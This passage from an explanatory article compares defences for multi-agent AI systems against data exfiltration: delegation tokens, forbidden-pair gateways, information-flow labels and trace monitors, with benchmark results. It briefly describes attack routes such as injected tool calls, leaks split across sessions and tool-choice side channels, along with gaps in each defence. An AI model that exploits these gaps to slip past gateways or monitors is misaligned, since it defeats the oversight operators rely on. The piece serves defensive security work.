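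To test the gateway without relying on a model's resistance to attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. This result depends heavily on having a complete list of forbidden pairs. In a separate test on InjecAgent, the gateway blocked all 544 data thefts, but removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of them through.

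The slowest 1% of checks took at least 0.24 milliseconds, but the task completion rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve certain actions. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, because each session has its own history.

AGENTCAP has a similar check, which prevents it from issuing a token that would complete a forbidden combination within a session. Both systems therefore already add a simple monitor to their tokens.

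### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow labels are a compromise that attaches the relevant history to the data, like the label suggested for record *r* in the first section. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent design called FIDES, in which a label records who may read a piece of data and whether its source is trusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one text, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that all the recipients may read the data.

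FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable, which the agent passes on without reading, so that labels don't restrict everything the agent does. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL, a related design, also keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and, using GPT-4o, completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. It doesn't cover indirect leaks, in which an outsider learns something from the agent's choice of tools.

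Labels can also deal with replies. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that copies labels along with messages between agents and keeps them until an explicit rule allows release. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent's result comes back as a sealed, labelled value, so receiving it doesn't restrict what the caller may do next.

The drawback is that restrictions accumulate as data from different sources mixes, an effect known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and found that the loss of usefulness depended strongly on the structure of the agent network, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 for some features. A call graph that grows without a plan may therefore become less useful even if every label is correct.

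### When to use tokens and when to use monitors

Tokens are most useful where a company can't observe the whole run. Suppose a vendor's agent makes a dozen hidden calls before one of its helpers asks to use the company's database. A monitor would have no record of those calls, but the company's gateway could still check the helper's token. *HDP* (2026) describes a record of delegations that anyone can verify with only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. This verification works offline, but it can't then detect that a credential was recently revoked.

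Path rules still need monitors because, as *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) points out, a permission check evaluates one action and not the whole trace. A general permission to send email would be the same in both example runs. If a monitor receives every call, it may not need delegation tokens at all. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind in which one monitor covered several organisations, though few companies could arrange that with outside firms.

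The two approaches work well together because tokens can limit every agent, including those that send the monitor no events, and the monitor can check combinations and approvals at the company's own gates. A chain of tokens also shows which delegation an action belongs to. Mishra and Sharad found that ordinary logs may not reveal this. The monitor can use the chain to match an email to the right task, even if the agent that sent it has just joined.

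### The example rule with credentials

Muruaga's forbidden pairs would stop the leak of customer record *r*, but they are too strict for the example rule. If the company forbids reading a customer record and emailing outsiders in the same session, the gateway blocks the email even after a manager has approved it. Exceptions must be in place before the session starts.

A better solution is to make the approval a token. When a manager approves the release of *r*, the approval system issues the intake agent a token for emailing text from *r* to a particular address. The intake agent passes it to the summarising agent, which passes it to the mail agent. In the original trace nobody approved the release, so there is no token and the gateway refuses the email. In the second run the token arrives with the summary, and the gateway needs no other record of the run. If the manager withdraws the approval,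 the system revokes the token, and the gateway blocks the email once it receives the revocation.

The gateway still has to detect that the email contains text from *r*. Otherwise the mail agent could send the summary using a token for a harmless email about a delivery. The summary can carry the label "*r*", and the gateway can then require a valid token for every record on the label. If the summarising agent drops the label, the gateway should treat the text as containing everything the agent may have received, as Wei and Xiong advise. With reliable labels, this design also handles several records in one task, because an email needs approval only for the records it draws on.

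The limit on further delegations can cause false refusals. With the limit of two in the table above, the summarising agent can't add a translator before the mail agent, because the translator couldn't pass on the token it received. The gateway would then refuse an email that the manager had approved. A higher limit would allow the translator, but more agents could receive the authority to release *r*.
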